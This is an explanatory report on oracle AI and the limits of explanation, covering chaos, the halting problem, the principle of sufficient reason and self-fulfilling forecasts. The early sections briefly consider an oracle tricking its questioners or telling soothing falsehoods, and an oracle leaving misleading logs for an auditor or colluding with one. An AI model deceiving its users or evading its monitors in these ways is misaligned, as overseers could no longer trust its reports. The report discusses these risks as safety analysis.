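# Could an AI Oracle Explain Everything?

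## What an oracle AI is and what "explaining everything" would require

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. It does not move money, steer vehicles or run laboratories, and people decide for themselves how to act on its answers. Researchers have discussed such systems mainly as a possibly safer way to use a machine far more intelligent than its makers. The idea also raises the question of whether a system that gives people the best possible information could know everything, explain all of it, and supply reasons good enough to act on when lives are at stake.

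### Where the idea came from

The word "oracle" came into computing from mathematical logic. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) imagined a machine that could consult an oracle on problems no ordinary machine could solve. He said nothing about the oracle's nature except that it "cannot be a machine". Turing's oracle gives a verdict without reasons. Fiction has its own oracles, such as the Brazen Head of medieval legend, a metal head that answered whatever its owner asked, and the all-knowing computers of science fiction.

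The idea of an oracle AI as a safety proposal dates from the 2000s. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, by Pablo, tentatively credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The suggestion was already familiar by 2008, when Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) responded to people who kept reinventing it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and that definition has lasted. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later compared oracles with other types of system. Grace (2014), in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, explains that a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own. By Bostrom's standard, a pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle, though only for arithmetic.

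Saying that an oracle AI "only answers questions" describes its behavior but not how it works inside. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012) divides the proposals by whether the system has goals. A "True Oracle AI" is an agent with a goal, such as answering every question well, and it gives answers in order to achieve that goal. An "Oracular non-AI" has no goals and works like an enormous calculator that takes in questions and returns answers. This second category includes three kinds of program: advisors, which compute what people ought to do; question-answerers; and predictors, which assign probabilities to future data.

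The division matters for explanation because an agent with a goal might choose its words for their effect. If its goal is to satisfy the questioner, a soothing falsehood may work as well as the truth. Muehlhauser listed some behaviors a designer would have to forbid, such as tricking the questioner into asking easy questions, and concluded that a true oracle is safe only if its goal is fully compatible with human values. That seems too strong because, as one reader objected at the time, nobody had shown that every combination of limited goals and physical restraints must fail. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded more cautiously that an oracle is probably safer than an unrestricted AI.

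Yudkowsky doubted that an oracle without goals could be very capable. He argued that to answer a hard question, a system has to decide what to find out, choose methods and pick one answer from a vast number of possible ones, which amounts to pursuing a goal even if no one calls it that. A calculator can answer some questions without doing any of this, but the argument has more force against a system that must plan its own research.

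### Three claims in one

The statement that an oracle AI "could explain everything" combines three claims. The first is complete knowledge, which means that the oracle has the right answer to every question. The second is complete explanation, which means that it can explain every one of those answers to people. The third is that its explanations are adequate reasons for action, which means that they are good enough to justify a particular choice, given what is at stake and how wrong they might be.

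None of these guarantees the others. Turing's oracle gives the right answers without explaining them. A good schoolteacher explains well but knows only a small part of what there is to know. A smoke alarm gives almost no information about the fire, but its noise is an adequate reason to leave the building.

Different cases therefore test different claims. The hardest tests of complete knowledge are Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that calculates the whole future from the present state of the world, and the forecast of a bank run, which can cause the run it predicts. Complete explanation is tested when a bank's software refuses a loan and the applicant wants a short, accurate account of why, when chess grandmasters try to learn from the program AlphaZero, and when language models describe how they reached their answers. Computer-checked proofs show that knowledge is possible without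 explanation, since a mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true without understanding why. Scientist AI, a design for honest answers from an approximate model, and a hospital diagnosis both concern adequate reasons.

### Three questions about one dam

Suppose an oracle monitors a dam above a town of 4,000 people, and tonight it advises evacuation. Everyone asks why, but they want different things explained.

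An engineer who asks why the dam will fail needs an answer about water and soil. Seepage is carrying away the foundation, and the reservoir is higher than it has ever been. A safety inspector who asks why the system predicts this needs an answer about the system. Readings from two pressure sensors rose, and the pattern resembled the records of earlier failures. A resident with small children who asks why people should leave needs to know that the water would reach the first houses in 25 minutes, and that a false alarm would mean spending a night in a school hall.

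A good answer to one of these questions may not answer another. If one of the two sensors is broken, the system reached its conclusion partly through a fault, even if the foundation really is washing away. If the chance of failure tonight is only one in twenty, the dam will most likely hold, leaving no failure to explain, but the residents may still have an adequate reason to go.

Philosophical theories of explanation address only some of these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that these theories concern why things happen and were never meant to capture the everyday sense in which people "explain" a decision by justifying it. They apply to the engineer's question and also to the inspector's, because a computer's output is something that happens. The resident is asking for a justification, which also requires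 facts about costs and values.

### What counts as an explanation

Modern discussion of explanation starts with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws. The premises must be true, the event must follow from them logically, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the derivation needs. For example, we can derive the position of Mars at a later date from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the Sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. Hempel thought such a derivation gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected. When laws give only probabilities, he required only that the premises make the event highly probable. A patient's recovery from a streptococcus infection is explained if the patient took penicillin and penicillin makes recovery highly probable.

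This is a natural standard for a machine that predicts, but it has awkward results. If the dam fails tonight when the chance of failure was only one in twenty, Hempel's account offers no explanation, because the failure was not to be expected. People also seem able to explain events without citing laws. The philosopher Michael Scriven's counterexample was that "my knee hit the desk" explains why an inkwell tipped over, though it mentions no law. Hempel replied that saying the knee "caused" the spill tacitly commits the speaker to some law connecting knees and inkwells. A more serious difficulty for an oracle is that something can predict an event without causing it. Muddy water at the foot of a dam is a sign that the foundation is eroding, so a system could forecast failures very well from the mud, but cleaning up the mud would not prevent them.

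Causal theories address this directly. Lewis (1986) argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers the accounts philosophers have developed since about 1990. In James Woodward's influential account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if someone had changed the cause. Unlike a forecast based on muddy water, however accurate, such an explanation of the dam's condition would let the engineer work out whether lowering the reservoir by three metres would save the dam.

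A third approach begins with the person asking. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argued that the same words can express several such questions. To know which one is meant, the answerer needs the topic (the fact in question), the contrast class (the alternatives the asker has in mind) and the relevance relation (the kind of reason that would count). For example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he ate the apple rather than the pear, and the answer could be that Eve offered him an apple. If it means why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, the answer has to give a motive.

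This kind of answer is a contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than a stated alternative. It can be much shorter than a full causal history. If someone asks why a dam failed when the one upstream survived the same flood, it may be enough to say that only the failed dam was built on sand.

Van Fraassen illustrated the point about context with a story. A French nobleman tells a guest that the shadow on his terrace is long because the tower is tall. A housemaid later tells the guest that the nobleman had killed a woman he loved, vowed that a shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and built the tower tall enough to cast it. The geometry is the same in both accounts, but the housemaid explains the tower's height by the shadow it was built to cast.

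Some answers are also better than others. Van Fraassen judged an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours what happened over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. At one university, each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. "Because she applied in history" therefore explains why Janet was turned down better than "because she is a woman", which is irrelevant once her department is known. Van Fraassen admitted that he had no precise formula for combining these tests.

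If this theory is right, explaining everything would take more than one explanation per fact, because each fact raises a separate why-question for every contrast someone might draw and every kind of reason they might want. Some of those questions assume something false and should get no direct answer. For example, if an oracle expects the dam to hold all week, it should reject the question of why the dam will fail on Tuesday rather than Wednesday.

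### The same fact for different askers

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, apply this idea to automated decisions. Their example is the question "Why is that car red?" Possible answers are that it reflects light with wavelengths of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it red, that nobody painted it blue, that red is the owner's favourite colour, and that the dealer had no other colour in stock. All five can be true reasons, but the wavelength answer suits a physics lesson and would be useless in a paint shop that has an order to turn red cars blue.

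Besold and Uckelman hold that a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They conclude that no single answer from a machine can be sure to explain a decision to everybody. This opposes an older view, which they find in the philosopher Robert Nozick, that explanation is a relation between facts and holds whether or not anyone knows of it. On Nozick's view, an oracle could possess every explanation while its users understood none of them. The claim that an oracle could explain everything to people therefore needs something closer to Besold and Uckelman's view. The third condition is the weakest part of their account because they leave open how much truth an explanation must contain, which matters a great deal for advice about a dam.

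### Understanding, faithfulness and the length of a rationale

In this report, understanding means grasping how facts depend on one another well enough to answer new questions about them. A resident who can repeat the word "seepage" has a piece of information, but would need some understanding to work out whether opening the spillway would help.

An explanation is comprehensible if its intended reader can follow and use it, and faithful if it matches how the system reached its answer. Besold and Uckelman describe systems whose explanations are comprehensible but not faithful, such as a program that supplies symbols to help users connect inputs to outputs while its inner workings remain a black box. They also describe the common technique of extracting a simpler model, such as a decision tree, from a neural network. The tree is easier to read, but it leaves out the details of what the network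 computes.

An explanation can be faithful to an oracle's reasoning and still be wrong about the world. An oracle answers from an internal model of whatever people ask it about, and in practice that model will omit or simplify some details. If the model treats the soil under a dam as uniform when it is not, a perfectly faithful account of the oracle's reasoning will repeat the mistake.

In an online discussion of Muehlhauser's taxonomy, the conflict between faithful and comprehensible explanations came up early. One reader asked what would change if an oracle attached a detailed rationale to everything it said. Another described two ways to do this, each with a problem. If asked to design a microbe that makes healthy bacon, the oracle could supply the genome with a document on how well the microbe works, but a reader might still wonder what else the microbe does. Or the oracle could list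 every design it had considered, why it rejected the others, and the procedure that produced the list, but that would be far more than people could ever check.

The first reader then suggested a separate auditor, a program outside the oracle's control that would summarise its logs at any level of detail. The reply was that a clever oracle might reason in ways that leave misleading logs for a simple auditor, while an auditor clever enough to notice might cooperate with the oracle. A defender of the auditor answered that such deception would take extra computation, which could show up in the electricity use. These were quick exchanges, and the participants said they had not thought much about the matter. The auditor's summary would also be an explanation, so somebody would still have to check whether it was faithful.

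## Laplace's demon: could anything know and explain everything?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and that can analyse all of these data. One formula would then give it the movements of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and it would be certain of everything in the future and the past. Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon. Laplace's essay was about probability, which people need because they know so much less. He thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence.

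The demon would be a perfect oracle. It could predict a dam failure tonight or a century from now. By Hempel's standard it could also explain every event, because it could derive each one from the laws of nature and an earlier state of the world. It could give Woodward's kind of explanation too, by calculating what would happen if the reservoir were lower. But the demon needs exact measurements and calculations that always finish. It also has to exist somewhere, and to explain everything, it must explain the world as a whole.

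### Measurement and chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The simplest example is the doubling map, a deterministic rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part from the result. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, then 0.2 (because 1.2 loses its 1), then 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 again.

Suppose somebody measures the starting number with an error of 2⁻³⁰, or about one part in a billion. Each step doubles the error. After 10 steps it is about one part in a million, and after 20 steps about one part in a thousand. After 30 steps it is as large as the whole range from 0 to 1, so the measurement no longer gives any information about where the number is.

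This happens because, in binary, doubling a fraction moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number deletes the digit that crosses the point. After 30 steps the first 30 digits are gone, and only digits that nobody measured remain. Predicting each further step therefore requires one more bit (binary digit) of precision. To predict 60 steps ahead, the initial error must be no more than 2⁻⁶⁰. If the range were a metre long, that error would be roughly two thousand times smaller than a proton.

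Heninger and Johnson (2023) wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They conclude that reducing the initial error extends a forecast only logarithmically, because uncertainty grows exponentially in a chaotic system. A machine with instruments a million times more precise would predict about 20 steps further in the doubling map, however intelligent it was.

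Heninger (2023) analysed a simplified pinball table with three round bumpers on a flat, frictionless board. Each bumper has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm. A ball that strikes a bumper slightly off its expected path leaves at a different angle, and its distance from the expected path grows until the next collision. With these measurements, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces, enough for the ball to miss a bumper it should have hit in the centre. The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics prevents better engineering from shrinking the initial error much further. Measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, which spoils the forecast just as quickly.

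Laplace could reply that his demon makes no measurement errors. In the doubling map that would be enough, since exact knowledge of the start gives exact knowledge of every later step. But almost every starting number has an endless string of digits with no pattern that could shorten it, and no finite machine could store that. Quantum mechanics adds another difficulty because, on the usual understanding of the theory, an unmeasured particle has no precise position for the demon to know, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains.

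### How far ahead the weather can be known

The weather may have a stricter limit than the doubling map, where one more bit always adds one more step. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose such a model can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but errors in the smaller eddies that the model can now represent grow twice as fast, so the forecast extends by only three and a half days. The next halving adds a day and three quarters, and so on. The total, 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), never exceeds 14 days.

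If Lorenz was right, reducing the initial error would not push the forecast past that horizon unless the error were removed completely. Palmer noted that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have this property, but physics-based simulations do behave roughly as Lorenz expected. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny errors in these simulations spread from storm clouds to the largest weather patterns in about two weeks.

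Recent work with machine learning has put the two-week figure in doubt. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) looked for better starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI weather model, using forecasts launched twice a day throughout 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather and adjusted the starting conditions step by step to reduce the difference. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. They also adjusted a smaller set of 61 forecasts over 32 days. In these, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful by the customary standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill to day 33.

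The method requires knowing the outcome first, so these were not ordinary forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four. Much of the original gain must therefore have come from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Still, good starting conditions for a month-long forecast seem to exist, at least for large-scale weather in this one model, but how to find them in advance is an open question.

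AI weather models may also forecast well partly because their training data omit small, fast processes. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny errors don't grow rapidly in these models as Lorenz described, and traced this to that omission. The models learn the average effect of the missing processes without inheriting their errors. Pangu-Weather comes in versions with time steps from one hour to 24 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version, whose errors grow more like those in physics-based models, did so for only 2.0 days.

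The same team trained networks to run the weather backwards, as Laplace's demon could. One network could reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, while a matching network could predict it up to 9.1 days ahead. Conventional simulations fail almost immediately when run backwards, because reversing friction and other dissipation makes small errors grow very quickly.

So an approximate model can give better answers than a more detailed one, at least about large-scale weather. That should somewhat reassure anyone building an oracle with less knowledge than the demon has. But AI weather models have trouble with unprecedented extremes, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing physics is part of the reason. When a dam's reservoir is higher than it has ever been, its operators most need forecasts of such extremes.

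### People, and ways around chaos

Many questions for an oracle would be about people, and AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects mixed evidence on whether they behave chaotically. Single neurons can behave chaotically under fairly natural conditions. The retina is a particularly clear example. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to each flash the same way. Above nine flashes a second, every other response differs. Above 12, the pattern repeats only every four flashes, and above 15 it becomes chaotic, at which point people say the light flickers.

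Evidence about whole brains is harder to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether normal brain recordings show chaos or only noise. The chaos is clear during epileptic seizures, when each extra bit of precision extends a forecast by 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so thirty more bits would add at most 15 seconds. Traffic flow can also be chaotic. The evidence for chaos in financial markets is weaker, and any pattern there would tend to disappear once people traded on it.

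A chaotic system can still be predictable in some respects. In the doubling map, nobody can predict where the number will be after a thousand steps, but for almost every starting point it will spend half its time below 0.5 and a tenth of its time between 0.3 and 0.4. An oracle could be quite sure of those proportions. Heninger and Johnson point out that this works only while the proportions stay constant. Some chaotic systems drift, or settle into different patterns depending on how they start, and then even the statistics can become unpredictable. AI Impacts reports that chaos in people is often of these kinds.

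A chaotic system can also be steered. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online reply to the AI Impacts argument, gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its swings are chaotic, but rapid vibration can hold it predictably upright. The reply adds that if the argument from chaos is meant to show that planning is hopeless, it would rule out human planning too, yet people live among the same chaotic systems and plan anyway.

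Skilled pinball players do something similar. Heninger observes that they catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it safely, keeping it away from the bumpers, where nobody can predict its path. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objected that an unpredictable table therefore doesn't show a limit on a player's skill. The objection seems right about skill, but it doesn't change the limit on prediction.

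According to AI Impacts, steering a system requires corrections that arrive faster than the errors grow and are of the same kind as the disturbances. If a brain amplifies uncertainty up from single atoms, controlling it would take atom-sized corrections inside the skull. A dam is much easier to manage. An oracle AI cannot open the spillway, but it can advise the operators to open it early, so that the town's safety no longer depends on exactly how much rain falls next week.

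### Questions that no single program can answer

Suppose now that measurement is perfect and the demon only has to calculate. Some programs finish and give a result, while others run forever, such as one that tries to print the last digit of pi. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The task of deciding this is called the halting problem.

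The proof begins by supposing that somebody has written such a method as a program, H. Given the text of any program and the input it will receive, H always finishes and correctly reports either "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. D runs H to find out whether P would halt if P received its own text as input.
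3. If H reports "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", D stops.

D can be run on its own text. If D halts, then H outputs "halts", which makes D loop forever. If D runs forever, then H outputs "runs forever", which makes D stop. Both cases are contradictory. D would be easy to build if H existed, so H cannot exist.

An oracle like the one Turing later imagined would have the same kind of limit. It could solve the halting problem for ordinary machines, but the same proof shows that neither the oracle nor any program using it can decide which programs that consult the oracle halt. A stronger oracle could decide that, but the same limit would then apply to programs that consult the stronger oracle.

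The result rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program's behaviour must remain unknown to everyone. Many programs obviously stop or obviously loop. Even the general problem is solvable for programs with a fixed amount of memory. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. This check would always finish eventually, though it would take impractically long for any sizeable n.

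A long history of failure doesn't show that a question is unanswerable either. One can write a program that looks for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and halts if it finds one, so anyone who knows whether the program halts also knows whether the conjecture is true. Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers, went unproved for more than 350 years until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and in 2026 AI systems solved several other famous problems that had been open for decades.

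Physicists have found versions of the halting problem in physics. Quanta Magazine describes an imaginary pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The ball's exact starting position encodes the data for a computation, the bumpers carry it out, and the ball leaves the box only if the computation halts. A demon with perfect knowledge of the ball and the bumpers would still have no general method for telling whether the ball gets out. Similarly, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no single procedure can determine, from the description of any material, whether exciting it out of its lowest energy state requires a definite minimum of energy.

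All of these systems depend on something infinite, such as a position with endless digits or an endless grid of particles, while laboratory objects have finitely many parts. Some researchers conclude that the results have little practical importance. Moore disagrees, because scientists understand finite things largely through infinite theories, for example when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. Both views have merit, but for an oracle AI, how much the results matter depends mostly on the type of question. Whether one dam will hold is a question about a finite object. A request for a rule covering every possible material may have no complete answer, and then the best reply is a proof that there is none, which Cubitt regards as an answer in its own right.

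### A question about the demon's own answer

The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that applies even in a finite universe without chaos, and even to devices more powerful than any computer. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) considered any device that can answer yes-or-no questions about the world, whether by observing, predicting or remembering. A short version of the argument, from *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017), can be put to the demon as a question. Suppose that at ten o'clock someone asks it: "At noon, will it be true that you were not thinking 'yes' at eleven?" The demon must settle on its answer by eleven. If it is then thinking "yes", the correct answer is no, and if it is thinking "no", the correct answer is yes. Being told the whole future in advance would not help the demon, because its answer at eleven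 would be wrong either way.

Adding more demons does not help either, since the whole team counts as one larger device, and someone can ask about the team's conclusion. Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each reliably infer the other's conclusions if people can set them up independently. These results apply to any device that is part of the universe it answers questions about. That includes an oracle AI, because it runs on computers in the universe, though Laplace might place his demon outside it.

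Wolpert claims to have refuted Laplace only "in a limited sense", and the qualification is fair. For each device there is some question it must get wrong, but a different device may be able to answer it easily. A bystander could watch the demon and correctly report what it was thinking at eleven. The questions a device must get wrong are also peculiar ones about its own conclusions, and hardly anybody needs them answered. Forecasts that can change people's behavior, such as a prediction of a bank run, are a more practical worry, but they involve a different mechanism.

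### Why is there this world and not another?

A demon outside the universe that knew every fact in it could explain Tuesday's events by Monday's, and Monday's by Sunday's. Someone might still ask why this whole history happened and not some other. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that this question must have an answer, because nothing happens without a reason that someone who knew enough could give. Philosophers call this the principle of sufficient reason. In its strongest form, it states that every fact has an explanation.

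The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that the principle cannot be right. His argument distinguishes contingent truths, which could have been false (a town stands below the dam), from necessary truths, which could not (two and two make four). Blado (2024), in *The PSR and the Nature of Explanation*, sets out the argument step by step. We can join all the contingent truths into one enormous statement, which says that the town stands there, that the reservoir is full, and so on. This statement is itself contingent, because it would be false if any part of it were. If every fact has an explanation, something must explain why this statement is true.

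If the explanation is contingent, it is one of the truths in the enormous statement. Van Inwagen assumed that whatever explains a joint statement explains each of its parts, so the explanation would have to explain itself, and no contingent truth seems able to do that. If the explanation is necessary, and a full explanation guarantees what it explains, then everything in the enormous statement had to be true and nothing was contingent. Van Inwagen concluded that we must therefore accept that some facts have no explanation.

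If the argument works, complete explanation is impossible even for a being that knows everything. More intelligence or better instruments would not help, because there would be no further fact to find. Philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion in several ways.

Alexander Pruss denies that an explanation must guarantee what it explains. A patient's smoking explains her lung cancer, although most smokers never develop the disease. In the same way, a necessary truth might explain a contingent world without making it inevitable. This view fits ordinary explanations well, including Hempel's example of penicillin, which explains a patient's recovery by making it probable. But it leaves some contrastive questions open. If the same reason could have led to a different world, it does not seem to explain why this world exists rather than that one. An oracle that relied on Pruss's reply could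 explain every fact and still leave some why-questions unanswered.

Another reply is that the enormous statement does not exist. Samuel Levey compares the argument to paradoxes in mathematics, where collecting all sets into a single set leads to contradiction. Perhaps any attempt to gather all contingent truths similarly leaves some out. Each truth could then have its explanation, and there would be no statement combining them all that also needed one. An oracle could always answer the next "why?", but it would never reach an answer that covered everything.

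Michael Della Rocca accepts the consequence that van Inwagen thought absurd, that everything is necessary. Della Rocca (2023), in *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, supports the principle with a new version of an argument by Leibniz. But if the reservoir could not have been any lower, it is hard to say what an engineer learns by asking what would have happened if it had been. The principle may also lead to conclusions that most of its supporters don't want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* reports that in a 2020 book Della Rocca uses it to argue that nothing exists except a single being with no distinctions in it. On that view there would be no separate facts for an oracle to explain.

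Blado questions the assumption that whatever explains a joint statement explains each part of it. In one of his examples, a right-handed terrorist plans to set off a bomb at noon, but a dog bites his right hand, so he sets it off with his left. The bite seems to explain the joint fact that he used his left hand and the bomb went off, but it does not explain why the bomb went off, since that would have happened anyway. If Blado is right, a contingent truth could explain the enormous statement without explaining itself. But the bite may explain only the part about the hand, not the joint fact. And even if Blado's reply succeeds, the demon would still need to explain the contingent truth that explains the whole.

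The remaining option is to agree with van Inwagen that some facts are brute, or true for no reason. The basic laws of physics might be like this, or the universe's initial state. Shamik Dasgupta offers a more moderate version, in which explanations end with facts that are not the sort of thing to have an explanation, much as definitions are not the sort of thing to have a proof. These might include facts about what it is to be a particular kind of thing. Fatema Amijee defends the principle on practical grounds, arguing that anyone trying to explain a fact has to assume that it has an explanation, at least until they discover that it is brute. That seems a sensible rule for an oracle's research, but it does not show that the oracle will always find an explanation.

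None of these replies is decisive. Pruss's is probably the easiest to accept, since science already explains many things by causes that only make them likely. Even if the principle of sufficient reason is true, people might not be able to understand every reason. According to the encyclopedia, it is hard to see why the world should be intelligible to any particular kind of creature, unless a benevolent creator arranged it that way. A demon might have an explanation for everything but be unable to make us understand some of those explanations.

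### What an adviser could still answer

Most of what people want to know lies well inside these limits. The engineer at the dam needs a forecast for tonight, which is short-range enough to be possible despite chaos. To plan an evacuation, she doesn't need a method that can determine whether any given program will halt, or an explanation of why the world exists. An adviser could answer a vast number of questions like hers without being able to answer every question. It could also be open about where its knowledge stops, as weather forecasters are when they give a chance of rain for Friday but only a seasonal average for a day two months away.

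## A bank-run forecast that changes what it predicts

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle on Monday how likely a bank is to fail by Friday, and prints the answer. A bank lends out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank can fail if too many of them want their money at once. A high forecast frightens customers into withdrawing, which makes failure more likely, while a low forecast keeps them calm. Even if the oracle has complete information about the bank's loans and its depositors' temperaments, the chance of failure still depends on what the newspaper prints.

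A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it come true, and self-defeating if publishing it makes it false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a self-defeating example, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads governments to impose social distancing, and then the cases don't rise.

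### Three accurate forecasts for one bank

Let p be the published chance of failure, and let f(p) be the true chance once the public knows p. The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank run with accurate forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. Their f is a curve, but a version made of straight lines is easier to work through:

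- Up to p = 0.2, nobody worries, and f(p) = 0.05.
- Between p = 0.2 and p = 0.6, f rises in a straight line from 0.05 to 0.9.
- Above p = 0.6, everyone who is going to panic has already done so, and f(p) stays at 0.9.

On the low flat stretch the true chance is always 5%, so the only accurate forecast there is 5%. On the high flat stretch the only accurate forecast is 90%. In between, f rises by 0.85 while p rises by 0.4, so the slope is 2.125 and f(p) = 0.05 + 2.125(p − 0.2). Setting this equal to p gives 1.125p = 0.375, or p = 1/3. The accurate forecasts for the bank are therefore 5%, 33.3% and 90%. Any other number is wrong once the newspaper prints it. If it prints 50%, for example, the true chance becomes 69%.

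The middle forecast is unstable. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and each week its new forecast is the failure rate that followed the previous week's forecast. If the first forecast is 34%, later forecasts rise to 35%, 36%, 40%, 47%, 62% and finally 90%. If the first forecast is 32%, later forecasts fall to 5%.

### When an accurate forecast must exist

Suppose instead that the public is contrarian, so the bank is certain to fail if p is below 50% and certain to survive otherwise. A government could produce this pattern by guaranteeing all deposits whenever the forecast reaches 50%, if the bank cannot survive without the guarantee. No published forecast is then accurate, because any forecast below 50% should have been 100%, and any other should have been zero. The public makes the oracle wrong in the same way that the program D makes H wrong in the proof about the halting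 problem, by doing the opposite of what was predicted.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes how the debate continued in 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be accurate.

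For a single event, an accurate forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at most 0 at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere in that range, and the forecast there is accurate. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts that divide the probability among several outcomes. The result does not apply to the contrarian public, because f jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5.

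If many depositors panic at different points, f will be fairly smooth. Jumps are more likely when an institution uses a cut-off, for example when school counselors give extra attention to every student whose predicted score is below some threshold.

If the true chance of a run varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is accurate, but there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one if the true chance always moves by less than some fixed fraction of any change in the forecast. The bank can have three accurate forecasts only because, in the middle range, each extra percentage point in the newspaper's forecast raises the true chance of a run by more than two points.

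### Performative prediction

Machine-learning research on the problem began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies usually deal with such changes by retraining their models on new data, much as the newspaper updated its weekly figure. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if small changes in the model cause only small changes in people's behavior and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

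A model that has settled in this way is performatively stable, meaning the data collected after its release give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers. A newspaper that always prints 90% will see about 90% of such banks fail, and its records won't show that printing 5% would have been just as accurate. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), a stable model's errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best available model's.

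Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that continuity is unnecessary if the forecaster may choose at random between forecasts. A learning program can then efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react. For the contrarian public, the oracle could toss a coin for each bank and publish either 49.9% or 50%. Half the banks would fail, so the average forecast would be almost exactly right. But every bank given 49.9% would fail, and every bank given 50% would survive. Perdomo similarly concludes that forecasts can pass demanding tests of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

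### Which accurate forecast is the best information?

If the oracle publishes 90% and the bank fails, it can correctly explain that customers read the forecast, queued up and emptied the bank. But accuracy can't explain why it published 90% rather than 5%, because either forecast would have been accurate if published. The choice needs another reason, which depends on what people value.

Nearly everyone would choose 5% for a sound bank. But if the managers are hiding losses and another calm year would let them lose more of their customers' money, a regulator might prefer an early failure. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to steer events toward a particular outcome.

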